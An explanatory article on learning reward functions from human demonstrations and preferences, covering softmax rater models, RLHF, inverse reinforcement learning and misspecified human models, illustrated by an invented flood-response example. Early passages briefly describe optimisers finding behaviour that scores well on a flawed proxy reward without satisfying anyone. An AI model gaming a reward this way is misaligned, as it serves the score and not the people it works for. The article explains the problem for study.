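# Learning reward functions from inconsistent or time-pressed human raters

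## What a learned reward function is and what it assumes about people

A reward function gives each state, action or outcome a number for how good it is. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, this function defines the task, and the program searches for the behavior that collects the most reward. Reward learning means estimating the function from human evidence instead of writing it down directly. The evidence can be a demonstration, which is a record of a person doing the task, or a pairwise preference, which is a rater's choice of the better of two options. A rater is anyone who compares or scores options. Roboticists use reward learning, as do companies that train the language models behind chatbots. It always relies on an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, and that assumption matters most when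 raters contradict themselves or answer in a hurry.

### Why learn a reward instead of writing one

For some tasks, a person can write the reward by hand. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses as a first example a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. Writing a reward is harder for a robot that scrambles eggs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear which function. They add that a simple stand-in often produces behavior that scores well without satisfying anyone.

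An invented example shows the same difficulty outside robotics. A city official has to choose among flood-response plans and starts with a formula that subtracts one point per dollar of property damage. The top-scoring plan puts every pump beside the riverfront offices, because those buildings cost the most, and leaves a district of cheap rented housing under a meter of water. So the official adds a term for displaced households, and has to decide how many dollars one displaced household is worth. The bridge to the hospital then needs a term and a weight too. Every new weight is a guess, and a program that searches thousands of plans will tend to find ones that score well because some of the guesses are wrong.

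The same official can often pick the better of two finished plans in a few minutes. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, says it is "far easier to judge than to generate", and reward learning relies on this difference. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats even the hand-written formula only as evidence about the reward its author intended.

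*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave an early formal statement of the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Later work has mostly tried to relax the assumption that the behavior is optimal. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead of demonstrations. They trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots from contractors' choices between video clips one to two seconds long. The contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer and saw less than 1% of what the programs did.

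### The vocabulary, applied to a flood

A state is the situation at one moment, such as the river level, which roads are open, and where the pumps are. An action is something the city can do in that state, such as closing a bridge. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, from the first warning to the clean-up. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "close the bridge when the gauge passes four meters."

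Rewards arrive step by step along a trajectory, and discounting determines how much the later ones count. The usual method multiplies each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Suppose building a flood wall gives a reward of −5 this year and 4 in each of the next two years. The total is −5 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 1.84 with γ = 0.9 and −5 + 2 + 1 = −2 with γ = 0.5, so the city should build the wall in the first case but not in the second, although the undiscounted rewards are the same.

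A reward model is a trained network or formula that estimates the reward function from human data. People in the field often call both "the reward", which is confusing because the function represents what people want by definition, while the model's estimate of it can be wrong.

### From choices back to a reward

Learning a reward function starts with a human model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces that person's behavior or ratings. The learner (the program that does the fitting) then searches for the reward function that makes the data most likely. If it starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, it can use Bayes' rule to update those probabilities instead of choosing a single function.

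Jeon and colleagues showed that a wide range of behavior fits this recipe, once the learner treats it as a choice from a set of options. For a rater comparing two plans, the set is those two plans. For a person giving a demonstration, it is every trajectory that person could have carried out. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen "off" over "leave it running", which is evidence that stopping is better than whatever the robot was about to do. The learner usually has to guess the set, and a wrong guess can lead it to misread what people want. If the city used sandbags in its last flood because the pumps were out for repair, a learner that assumes the pumps were available will conclude that the city prefers sandbags to pumps.

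The commonest human model is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality. The chance of picking an option grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(\text{option } i) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta \, r_j)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of option *i*, the sum runs over all the options, and the rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the higher-reward option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity the chance of picking the best option approaches 100%. If three of the city's plans have rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0, then at β = 1 the exponentials are 2.72, 1.82 and 1, which add up to 5.54. The person therefore picks the first plan with probability 2.72 / 5.54, or 49.1%.

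| Plan | Reward | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the riverside early | 1.0 | 33.3% | 49.1% | 87.6% |
| Sandbags and pumps | 0.6 | 33.3% | 32.9% | 11.8% |
| Wait for the next forecast | 0 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 0.6% |

The learner uses the same model to infer the official's rewards from a choice. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two possibilities. Either the official cares about safety and has the rewards above, or the official cares about cost and has the same numbers in reverse order. The official then picks early evacuation. If β is 1, the probability that the official cares about safety rises from 50% to 73%. If β is 5, that one answer raises it to 99.3%. If β is 0, it stays at 50%. So β sets how much a single choice counts as evidence, and a learner that sets it too high will treat an accidental choice as nearly conclusive.

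Choices alone can't determine β, though. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities in the table unchanged, as does adding a constant to every reward. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. Christiano and colleagues, for example, rescaled their learned rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread.

### Why softmax, and where it strains

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that this family of models assumes each option has some true value to the person, who perceives it with some distortion. Statisticians call the softmax rule the multinomial logit model, and its two-option case the Bradley–Terry model. Jeon and colleagues justify the rule differently. They assume only that a person's choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best reward. The least committal distribution that fits this assumption (the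 one with maximum entropy) is the softmax, and a wider margin means a lower β. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) relays a third derivation, in which the softmax is the best policy for someone who starts out indifferent and has limited effort, again represented by β, to spend on finding out which options are good.

These derivations show that the rule is a sensible default. They don't show that people follow it, and in some ways people plainly don't.

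One objection, which goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu, is that the softmax treats near-duplicates as separate options. If evacuation and sandbags have equal rewards, each gets 50%. If the sandbag plan is then listed twice, with two different suppliers, each of the three entries gets a third, and support for evacuation drops from 50% to 33% although nobody has changed their mind.

Raters also sometimes press the wrong button on easy questions, but under the softmax, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues accounted for these slips by assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time, which keeps the modeled chance of a wrong pick at 5% or more however large the gap.

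People also learn as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) keeps the softmax but applies it to the person's current estimate of the reward, and assumes that this estimate converges on the true reward over time. Under that assumption, a rater's first ten answers about flood plans would deserve less trust than the last ten.

### Random error, systematic error and disagreement

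Under the softmax model, a person's mistakes are random and independent from one choice to the next. Such errors average out over many judgments. For example, if each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two plans, a majority of 11 raters picks it about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

Systematic error favors a particular answer, so adding raters can make the result worse. Suppose raters see photographs of the plans, and a concrete wall looks more reassuring than a drainage basin that would do more good. If each rater has a 60% chance of picking the wall, a majority of 11 raters will pick it 75% of the time and a majority of 101 raters 98% of the time, so hiring more raters makes the city more confident in the worse plan.

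Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show that the softmax model ignores habits. Suppose a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. If the learner already knows that shorter is better, the softmax model still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the days before. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the softmax to whole policies. They assume the person settles on a way of behaving and sticks to it, so four days of route A are strong evidence about the fifth. In Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen, this version predicted real players' behavior far more accurately than the ordinary softmax did. It still assumes that people are usually close to optimal.

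The reward is known in Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter example. Habit causes more error in reward learning, where the reward has to be inferred. If the commuter takes route A on four days, a softmax learner's only good explanation is that the person likes route A.

Inconsistency, where one rater gives conflicting answers to the same or equivalent questions, is easy to confuse in the data with disagreement, where different raters answer the same question differently. Suppose the city collects 100 answers to one question, and they split 60 to 40 for evacuation over sandbags. With β at 1, the softmax fit gives a reward gap of ln(60/40), about 0.41. If one wavering official gave all the answers, that gap fairly describes a mild preference. If the answers came from 60 riverside residents who badly want to leave and 40 shopkeepers who badly want to stay open, the gap doesn't match any of their preferences.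 The totals are identical in both cases, so the city can tell them apart only if it records who gave which answer and asks some people twice.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known use of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a raw language model into an assistant. Lambert's book describes RLHF in three steps, with OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT as the standard recipe.

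1. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people.
2. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer the higher number. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this.
3. The language model writes answers to more prompts (about 31,000), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

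The vocabulary shrinks a good deal on the way. The state is the prompt, the action is the entire answer, and the episode ends there, so developers normally leave out discounting. The third step also usually carries a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of the first, since the scores are only estimates. (RLHF papers write the strength of that penalty as β too. It has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.)

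In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say the second step assumes that raters have preferences about the answers, that the task captures those preferences, and that pooling recovers the truth when raters differ. They accept this as a fair approximation when all raters understand the criterion in the same way, their views are stable and the interface doesn't distort their answers, but doubt that contested questions of value meet those conditions.

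### Human ratings in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the answer, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, developers use that check as the reward. According to Lambert's book, most of the recent innovation has been in this area. Developers use preferences for the rest, which is largely style, tone and judgments that nobody can reduce to a test. For the city, a program could verify that a plan stays within budget, but not that it treats two neighborhoods fairly.

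Much of that remainder now goes to AI raters. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written principle. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI preference costs less than a cent. Some developers collect no new ratings. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, for example, took its rewards from an existing open reward model and used a well-known human preference dataset only for its prompts.

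People are still involved, however. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid crowd workers, but doesn't specify how much of the training depends on it. Experts also write rubrics, lists of criteria for one prompt, which serve as the reward. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports substantial gains from modest amounts of such data. A rubric gives partial credit, so an answer that meets seven of ten criteria earns more than one that meets three, whereas a pass-or-fail check would give both zero. People use their judgment to choose the criteria, before there is any answer to rate.

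The right balance between human and AI raters is unsettled, and Lambert knows of no study that measures it across a broad range of tasks. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI-written data has low noise and high bias. People's errors would then be mostly random and the AI's mostly systematic, which would be a good reason to keep paying for people. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that human raters' inconsistencies in two datasets also lean in particular directions, so the claim that human data has low bias needs checking for each new set of ratings.

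## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. It normally takes everything else about the task as given, including the states, the actions, the discount factor γ and the dynamics. The dynamics are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. For the city, the record might be a log of how an experienced official handled past floods, and the dynamics would come from a model of the river.

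### Why one record fits many rewards

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes how many different rewards make the same demonstrations optimal, and mentions a reward of zero everywhere as the extreme case. Under that reward, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal and the official's log is consistent with it. If the learner assumes only that the official acts optimally, no further observation can rule this reward out.

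Other solutions are harder to dismiss. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states in which the expert keeps returning to state 1. The expert's action there has a 40% chance of leading back to state 1 and a 30% chance each of leading to states 2 and 3. The expert may value state 1 itself, or may go there for the chance of reaching state 2 or state 3. Similarly, an official who always sends crews to the bridge first may care about the bridge or about the hospital behind it.

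*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, which left the problem of choosing one. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell preferred small rewards that are zero in most states, because these are simpler. This heuristic is reasonable, but nothing in the demonstrations supports it. Later methods either avoid the choice or make it in a more principled way.

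### Feature matching

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the share of homes that stay dry and whether ambulances can reach the hospital. The learner knows the features φ(s) of each state but not the weights *w*. What matters about a policy π is then how much of each feature it collects, on average and after discounting. Abbeel and Ng call these totals the feature expectations:

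$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right], \qquad \text{expected reward of } \pi = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are. So the learner can aim to match the expert's feature expectations, $\mu_E$, without knowing the weights:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
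2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. This means maximizing the smallest value of $w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu_j)$ over the policies *j*.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

When the procedure stops, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert's performance under the expert's true weights. A person can inspect the list and pick one. Abbeel and Ng prove that the procedure always stops, but note that it may not recover the expert's actual reward.

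They also give a formula for how many demonstrations are enough. With two features, γ = 0.9, and a 95% chance of coming within 10% of the largest possible total reward, it gives about 1,750. This is a worst-case figure and far fewer may be enough, but a city might have only a handful of floods on record.

If nobody wants to pick a policy from the list, a program can choose among them at random, but the resulting behavior can be unlike the expert's even when the averages match. Suppose that in the official's past floods, on average, 80% of homes stayed dry and ambulances could reach the hospital 60% of the time. One policy on the list puts everything into flood walls, which on average keeps 100% of homes dry but the hospital reachable only 20% of the time. Another keeps the roads clear, and its averages are 60% and 100%. Tossing a coin before each flood to choose between them gives averages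 of exactly 80% and 60%. However the two features are weighted, this random mix gets the same average reward as the official, although it may never produce a response that the official would recognize. Feature matching therefore suits tasks where the aim is to do as well as the expert in the same setting and nobody needs to know what the expert wanted.

### Bayesian inference

Ramachandran and Amir keep all the candidate rewards and give each one a probability. They apply the softmax rule to single actions, and in place of the immediate reward they use $Q^*(s,a;R)$, the total that someone could expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on, if *R* were the true reward. After observing the actions $a_i$ in the states $s_i$, the learner updates its probabilities:

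$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i, a_i; R))}{\sum_a \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i, a; R))}$$

*P(R)* is the prior, the probability of each reward before any observations. Multiplying the terms together assumes that the expert follows one fixed policy, isn't experimenting, and makes random mistakes instead of systematic ones.

For example, suppose the river is rising and the official can close a bridge or leave it open. An open bridge may flood an hour later, with people on it. The city considers two rewards equally likely. The safety reward is −1 for closing the bridge and −10 if an open bridge floods. The traffic reward is −3 for closing and −5 if an open bridge floods. If the chance of flooding is 30% and γ = 0.9, leaving the bridge open is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × (−10) = −2.7 under the safety reward, compared with −1 for closing it. Under the traffic reward,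 leaving it open is worth −1.35, compared with −3 for closing it. With β = 1, a competent but imperfect official closes the bridge with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.7) = 84.6% under the safety reward and 16.1% under the traffic reward. The log contains three such decisions.

| Chance of flooding | Official's choice | Probability of that choice, safety reward | Probability of that choice, traffic reward | Updated probability of the safety reward |
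|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Close | 84.6% | 16.1% | 84.0% |
| 10% | Leave open | 52.5% | 92.8% | 74.8% |
| 30% | Close | 84.6% | 16.1% | 94.0% |

The second decision is only weak evidence for the traffic reward. At a 10% risk, leaving the bridge open is worth −0.9 under the safety reward and closing it is worth −1, so an official who cares about safety would be nearly indifferent.

The city still has to act, with a 6% chance that the traffic reward is right. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Under this average, closing costs 1.12 and a flooded bridge costs 9.70, so the city should close the bridge when the chance of flooding is above 13%. The threshold would be 11% if the city were certain of the safety reward and 67% if it were certain of the traffic reward.

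The city can put what it already knows into the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward, one concentrated near zero when most states hardly matter, and one with peaks at both extremes for planning tasks with a few clear goals. They show that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm amounts to picking the most probable reward under a prior concentrated near zero. They prefer the average reward to the most probable one, because the posterior often has several peaks and the highest may not be representative.

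The Bayesian method takes a lot of computation because it has to solve the whole planning problem for each candidate reward, and there are usually many candidates. Ramachandran and Amir save time by moving through the candidates in small steps and reusing the previous solution, and they tested the method on problems with up to 1,000 states. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) say in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that practitioners prefer maximum-entropy methods because these scale better to large problems. The Bayesian method makes most sense when there are few demonstrations, some useful prior knowledge is available, and a decision depends on how uncertain the reward is.

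### Maximum-entropy inference

Ziebart and colleagues apply the softmax to whole paths instead of single actions. If $f_\zeta$ is the sum of the features along path ζ, and θ holds the reward weights, the probability of the path is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{\sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'})}$$

Many distributions over paths match the expert's average features, as the coin toss does. This one has the highest entropy, so it makes one path more likely than another only as far as matching the features requires. The learner picks the weights that make the demonstrated paths most likely, by maximizing the sum of their log probabilities. The gradient is the average features in the demonstrations minus the average that the current weights predict. If the official kept 80% of homes dry and the model predicts 70%, the learner raises the weight on dry homes.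 It stops when the two averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies.

This version assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behavior. This assumption is plausible for a driver choosing a route, but less so for an official whose main worry is whether the river will rise.

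If three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share a road before splitting, Ramachandran and Amir's single-action model gives the separate route 50% and the others 25% each, because it divides probability evenly at A and again at the split. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues count this as an advantage, since equally good routes should be equally likely. But under the maximum-entropy model, splitting a road into near-identical side streets also draws probability away from the alternatives, which is Debreu's objection to the softmax.

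They tested the models on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the reward used 22 features, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. On trips held out from training, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The single-action model scored 77.3%, and a model that assumed everyone takes the fastest route scored 72.4%. So most of the improvement over the fastest-route model came from learning a reward, and only 1.5 points from the choice between the two softmax models. The maximum-entropy model is a good choice when there are many demonstrations, the problem is large, and a single best estimate of the reward is enough.

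### Changes to a reward that leave behavior the same

Even with unlimited demonstrations and a correct human model, the learner can't identify a single reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which reward functions remain possible.

The simplest change is rescaling the reward by a positive number, which leaves the ranking of policies the same. The learner can recover the scale only if it already knows β.

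Potential shaping moves reward earlier or later in time. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, and change the reward for going from *s* to *s′* as follows:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except the one for the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Suppose the official can send pumps straight to a flooded street for a reward of 2, or stage them at a depot first for a reward of 1, followed by 0. If Φ is 10 at the depot and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9, staging the pumps earns 1 + 9 = 10 and moving them on earns −10. The discounted total is still 10 − 9 = 1, so the official's behavior stays the same.

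Skalse and Abate call another change S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. Suppose the city's old pumps work half the time. One reward function gives 2 if the pumps work and 0 if they fail, and another gives −1 if they work and 3 if they fail. Both average 1, so someone who wants the pumps to work and someone who wants them to fail would turn them on equally often.

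Skalse and Abate prove that a softmax demonstrator's behavior determines the reward except for potential shaping and S′-redistribution. They prove the same for maximum causal entropy, a related model in which the agent gets a bonus at each step for acting unpredictably. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the city uses the reward with the same dynamics and discount factor, because the rewards that fit the behavior all rank policies in the same order. If the demonstrator never makes a mistake, the learner can still recover the best policies, but in all but the simplest problems it can't reliably rank the rest. Occasional mistakes are informative because they show how much worse the alternatives are.

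### Using the reward in a new setting

A common reason to infer a reward instead of copying the behavior is to use it where conditions have changed. Ramachandran and Amir call the reward function the most "robust and transferable" description of a task, and Hong and colleagues make a similar case. Skalse and Abate's results show that a reward inferred from demonstrations in one environment isn't guaranteed to transfer.

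If the city buys pumps that always work, the two pump rewards no longer agree, since turning the pumps on earns 2 under one and −1 under the other. Suppose instead that a new administration discounts the future more heavily, with γ = 0.5. Under the original reward, staging the pumps is still worth 1 and sending them directly is worth 2. Under the shaped reward, staging is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the city would choose the depot. A smaller change in γ can lead to the same wrong choice if the potential is larger. With Φ = 1,000 at the depot and a new γ of 0.89, staging is worth 901 − 890 = 11.

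Skalse and Abate prove this in general. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how much someone could lose by optimizing one when the other is true. After any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, the demonstrations are consistent with rewards that differ by the maximum of 1. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, if actions have some effect on what happens next.

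These worst-case results don't imply that a learned reward will usually fail in a new setting. Few people would consider a reward that gives 901 for visiting a depot and −1,000 for leaving it plausible, and a prior that favors small rewards makes it improbable. However, more demonstrations from the same environment won't help distinguish the two rewards, because both fit the data equally well and the prior alone determines their relative probabilities.

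Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards can remove some of the ambiguity. If the reward may depend only on the state and the action, not on the outcome, S′-redistribution alone is no longer possible. But the restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and the official presumably cares whether the pumps work. Watching the same person in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity, an idea Skalse and Abate credit to earlier work. If the official also turns on the new pumps, the reward for failure becomes a much less likely explanation.

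### Demonstrations or comparisons

Demonstrations are most useful when people can do a task but can't explain how they weigh its parts, as Abbeel and Ng say of their own driving. A demonstration also contains many decisions, while one pairwise preference carries at most one bit of information. The records may already exist. The taxi data, for example, came from over 3,000 hours of ordinary work, and the drivers didn't have to stop to answer questions.

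A rater can compare two behaviors without being able to do the task, and the learner can fit a reward to these comparisons without knowing the dynamics or solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. Comparisons can also cover situations that competent people avoid. The official's log probably contains no flood in which the city abandoned the hospital, so the learner can infer little from it about how bad that would be, but a rater can compare two plans that both abandon the hospital.

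A comparison can also settle some questions that demonstrations leave open. The city can find out which pump reward is right just by asking the official whether it's better for the pumps to work or to fail. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards rank all gambles over trajectories from a given starting state the same way, they can differ only by potential shaping and rescaling. So a rater who reliably compared enough of these gambles would remove the ambiguity about outcomes, and the reward would carry over to new dynamics. The ambiguity from potential shaping would remain, so a change in the discount factor could still lead the city to the wrong plan.

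## When demonstrators plan badly or run out of time

Suppose a flood officer has a few minutes to decide where to send a crew. Clearing a nearby drain takes two steps and is worth 1 point, while protecting the hospital's power supply takes four steps and is worth 3 points. The officer only has time to think two steps ahead, so they send the crew to the drain without considering the power supply.

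A learner is given that the drain is worth 1 and assigns equal probability to the power supply being worth 3 or 0. It models the officer as planning all four steps and choosing by the softmax rule with β = 1 and no discounting. Under this model, the chance of choosing the drain is e¹ / (e¹ + e³) = 0.119 if the power supply is worth 3, and 0.731 if it is worth 0. Each time the officer chooses the drain, the odds against the power supply's true value, 3, are multiplied by about 6.1. After five such choices, they are about 8,700 to 1. With the correct human model, the odds would still be even, because someone who looks two steps ahead picks the drain whatever the power supply is worth.

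Even a perfect demonstrator leaves some doubt about the reward function. But when a demonstrator plans badly or runs out of time and the learner doesn't account for it, the learner becomes nearly certain of the wrong reward function, and more demonstrations make it more certain.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, study errors of this kind by altering the Bellman equation, which defines perfect planning:

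$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

The value of a state is the reward from the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the possible outcomes. A program can solve this equation by setting all the values to zero and then updating them repeatedly, looking one step further ahead with each round. The flood officer plans as if the program had stopped after two rounds. Chan and colleagues model other biases by changing other parts of the equation.

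| Part changed | Bias | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Random error | A softmax with parameter β replaces the maximum |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Illusion of control | Each probability is raised to a power *n* and rescaled, so a large *n* makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem likelier than they are, or bad ones do |
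| Reward | Loss aversion | Large gains and losses count for less than their full size, and losses get an extra weight *c* |
| Sum of present and future reward | Neglect of duration | The best single moment counts, not the total |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness | γ is too low, or planning stops after *h* steps |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones |

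Chan and colleagues tested these biases on simulated people, because they couldn't assign a bias to a real person or check what that person wanted. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person with a known reward and bias acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the learner updated its probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. They scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the final probability it gave to the true reward, so a lower score is better.

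A learner that assumed the softmax model did much worse than one with the correct human model, and sometimes worse than one that ignored the behavior and kept its prior. The flood officer example shows how a learner can end up worse than its prior. The prior gives the truth a probability of 50%, for a log loss of 0.69. After five choices, the softmax learner gives it about 0.01%, for a log loss of 9.07.

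The human model didn't have to be exact, however. The learner often did much better than with the softmax if it knew the type of bias but not its strength. It also did better if it confused the two kinds of short-sightedness in the table. A city that knows only that its officers were rushed should therefore probably use a rough model of short planning instead of assuming full planning with random errors.

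### When a bias reveals more than good planning

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about the reward than a perfect planner can, provided the learner models the bias correctly. Suppose the learner knows that the power supply is worth 3 but not whether the drain is worth 1 or 0. A perfect planner goes to the power supply either way, so the learner finds out nothing about the drain. An officer who looks two steps ahead clears the drain only if it is worth 1, so the learner can infer its value from a single choice.

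In the random problems, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner inferred the reward better than it did from a perfect planner. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. Since researchers can't choose how biased a real demonstrator is, these results don't show that a typical person's bias helps.

In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four reward functions, so a learner that gave each one a probability of 25% would have a log loss of 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the log loss was 1.383, barely better than guessing, because the driver merged between two other cars whatever the reward was. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the log loss fell to 0.690, because short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged.

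Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task for a robot. This might be useful in a simulator, but a city can't ask its officers to neglect the hospital during a real flood.

### How accurate the human model has to be

No human model will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model produces only a small error in the reward. Hong and colleagues prove one theorem that suggests it does and one that suggests it doesn't. Their learners pick the reward parameters that make the demonstrations most likely. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence, which is zero when the assumed and actual chances of each action are the same.

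The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a pump anywhere between 0 and 1. For any assumed human model and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and under every reward. The reward inferred for that demonstrator is still badly wrong, with a squared parameter error more than half the largest possible. The theorem requires each demonstrated action to be the one the demonstrator was most likely to take, so the error isn't caused by unlucky data.

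The proof uses peculiar demonstrators. In one example, the reward has a parameter θ between 0 and 1, and higher values favor higher pump settings. The demonstrator behaves exactly as the learner assumes unless θ is below 0.001, in which case settings in a tiny window around the observed one become a billion times more likely. If the window is a trillionth wide, it contains only about 0.1% of the demonstrator's choices, so the assumed model is almost right. But if the observed setting is 0.9, the learner infers that θ is close to 1, while under the correct model, a value below 0.001 is far more likely. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, and it is hard to see why a person would behave this way.

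The optimistic theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that only one setting of the reward parameters fits the data best under the true human model. The second is that the assumed and actual policies are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount *c*. Then

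$$\text{expected squared error in } \theta \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average KL divergence}$$

The average is over the states the demonstrator visits, and only under the true reward. For example, with *c* = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08. Halving the error in the human model halves this bound.

Roughly, log-concavity rules out an action that becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it. The flood officer's choices violate it too, because the chance of choosing the drain stays the same whatever the value of the power supply. The first assumption also fails, since every value of the power supply fits the officer's choices equally well. The theorem therefore doesn't cover one of the simplest kinds of short planning.

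It does better with milder short-sightedness, in which the person discounts too heavily but still gives distant rewards some weight. Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence by a multiple of the gap between the assumed and actual discount factors, but the multiple grows quickly for patient people. With two actions and rewards of at most 1, confusing γ = 0.5 with 0.49 gives a bound of 0.16, while confusing 0.9 with 0.89 gives 3.6. A divergence of 3.6 would allow for a person who always takes an action that the model gives a 3% chance.

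Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than these bounds. In small grid mazes and a moon-landing game, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the human model. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the learner's human model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the learner inferred the landing pad's position more accurately. This evidence comes from real mistakes, but it covers only one game, and the learner had just one unknown number to infer.

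### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong assumptions are harmless if the learner has unlimited data. They count an assumption as harmless if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

| What the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
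|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | None | None (the ranking can be wrong even if the assumption is true) |
| Softmax | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics under either standard.

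The softmax comes out best and tolerates a wrong β, but only if the true β is the same in all states. If officials are careful about bridges and hasty about pumps, a learner with a single β can still find the best policies, because the best action is still the most likely one in every state, but it may rank the other policies wrongly. Even this weaker result doesn't cover the flood officer, who is most likely to choose the drain although the power supply is the better choice.

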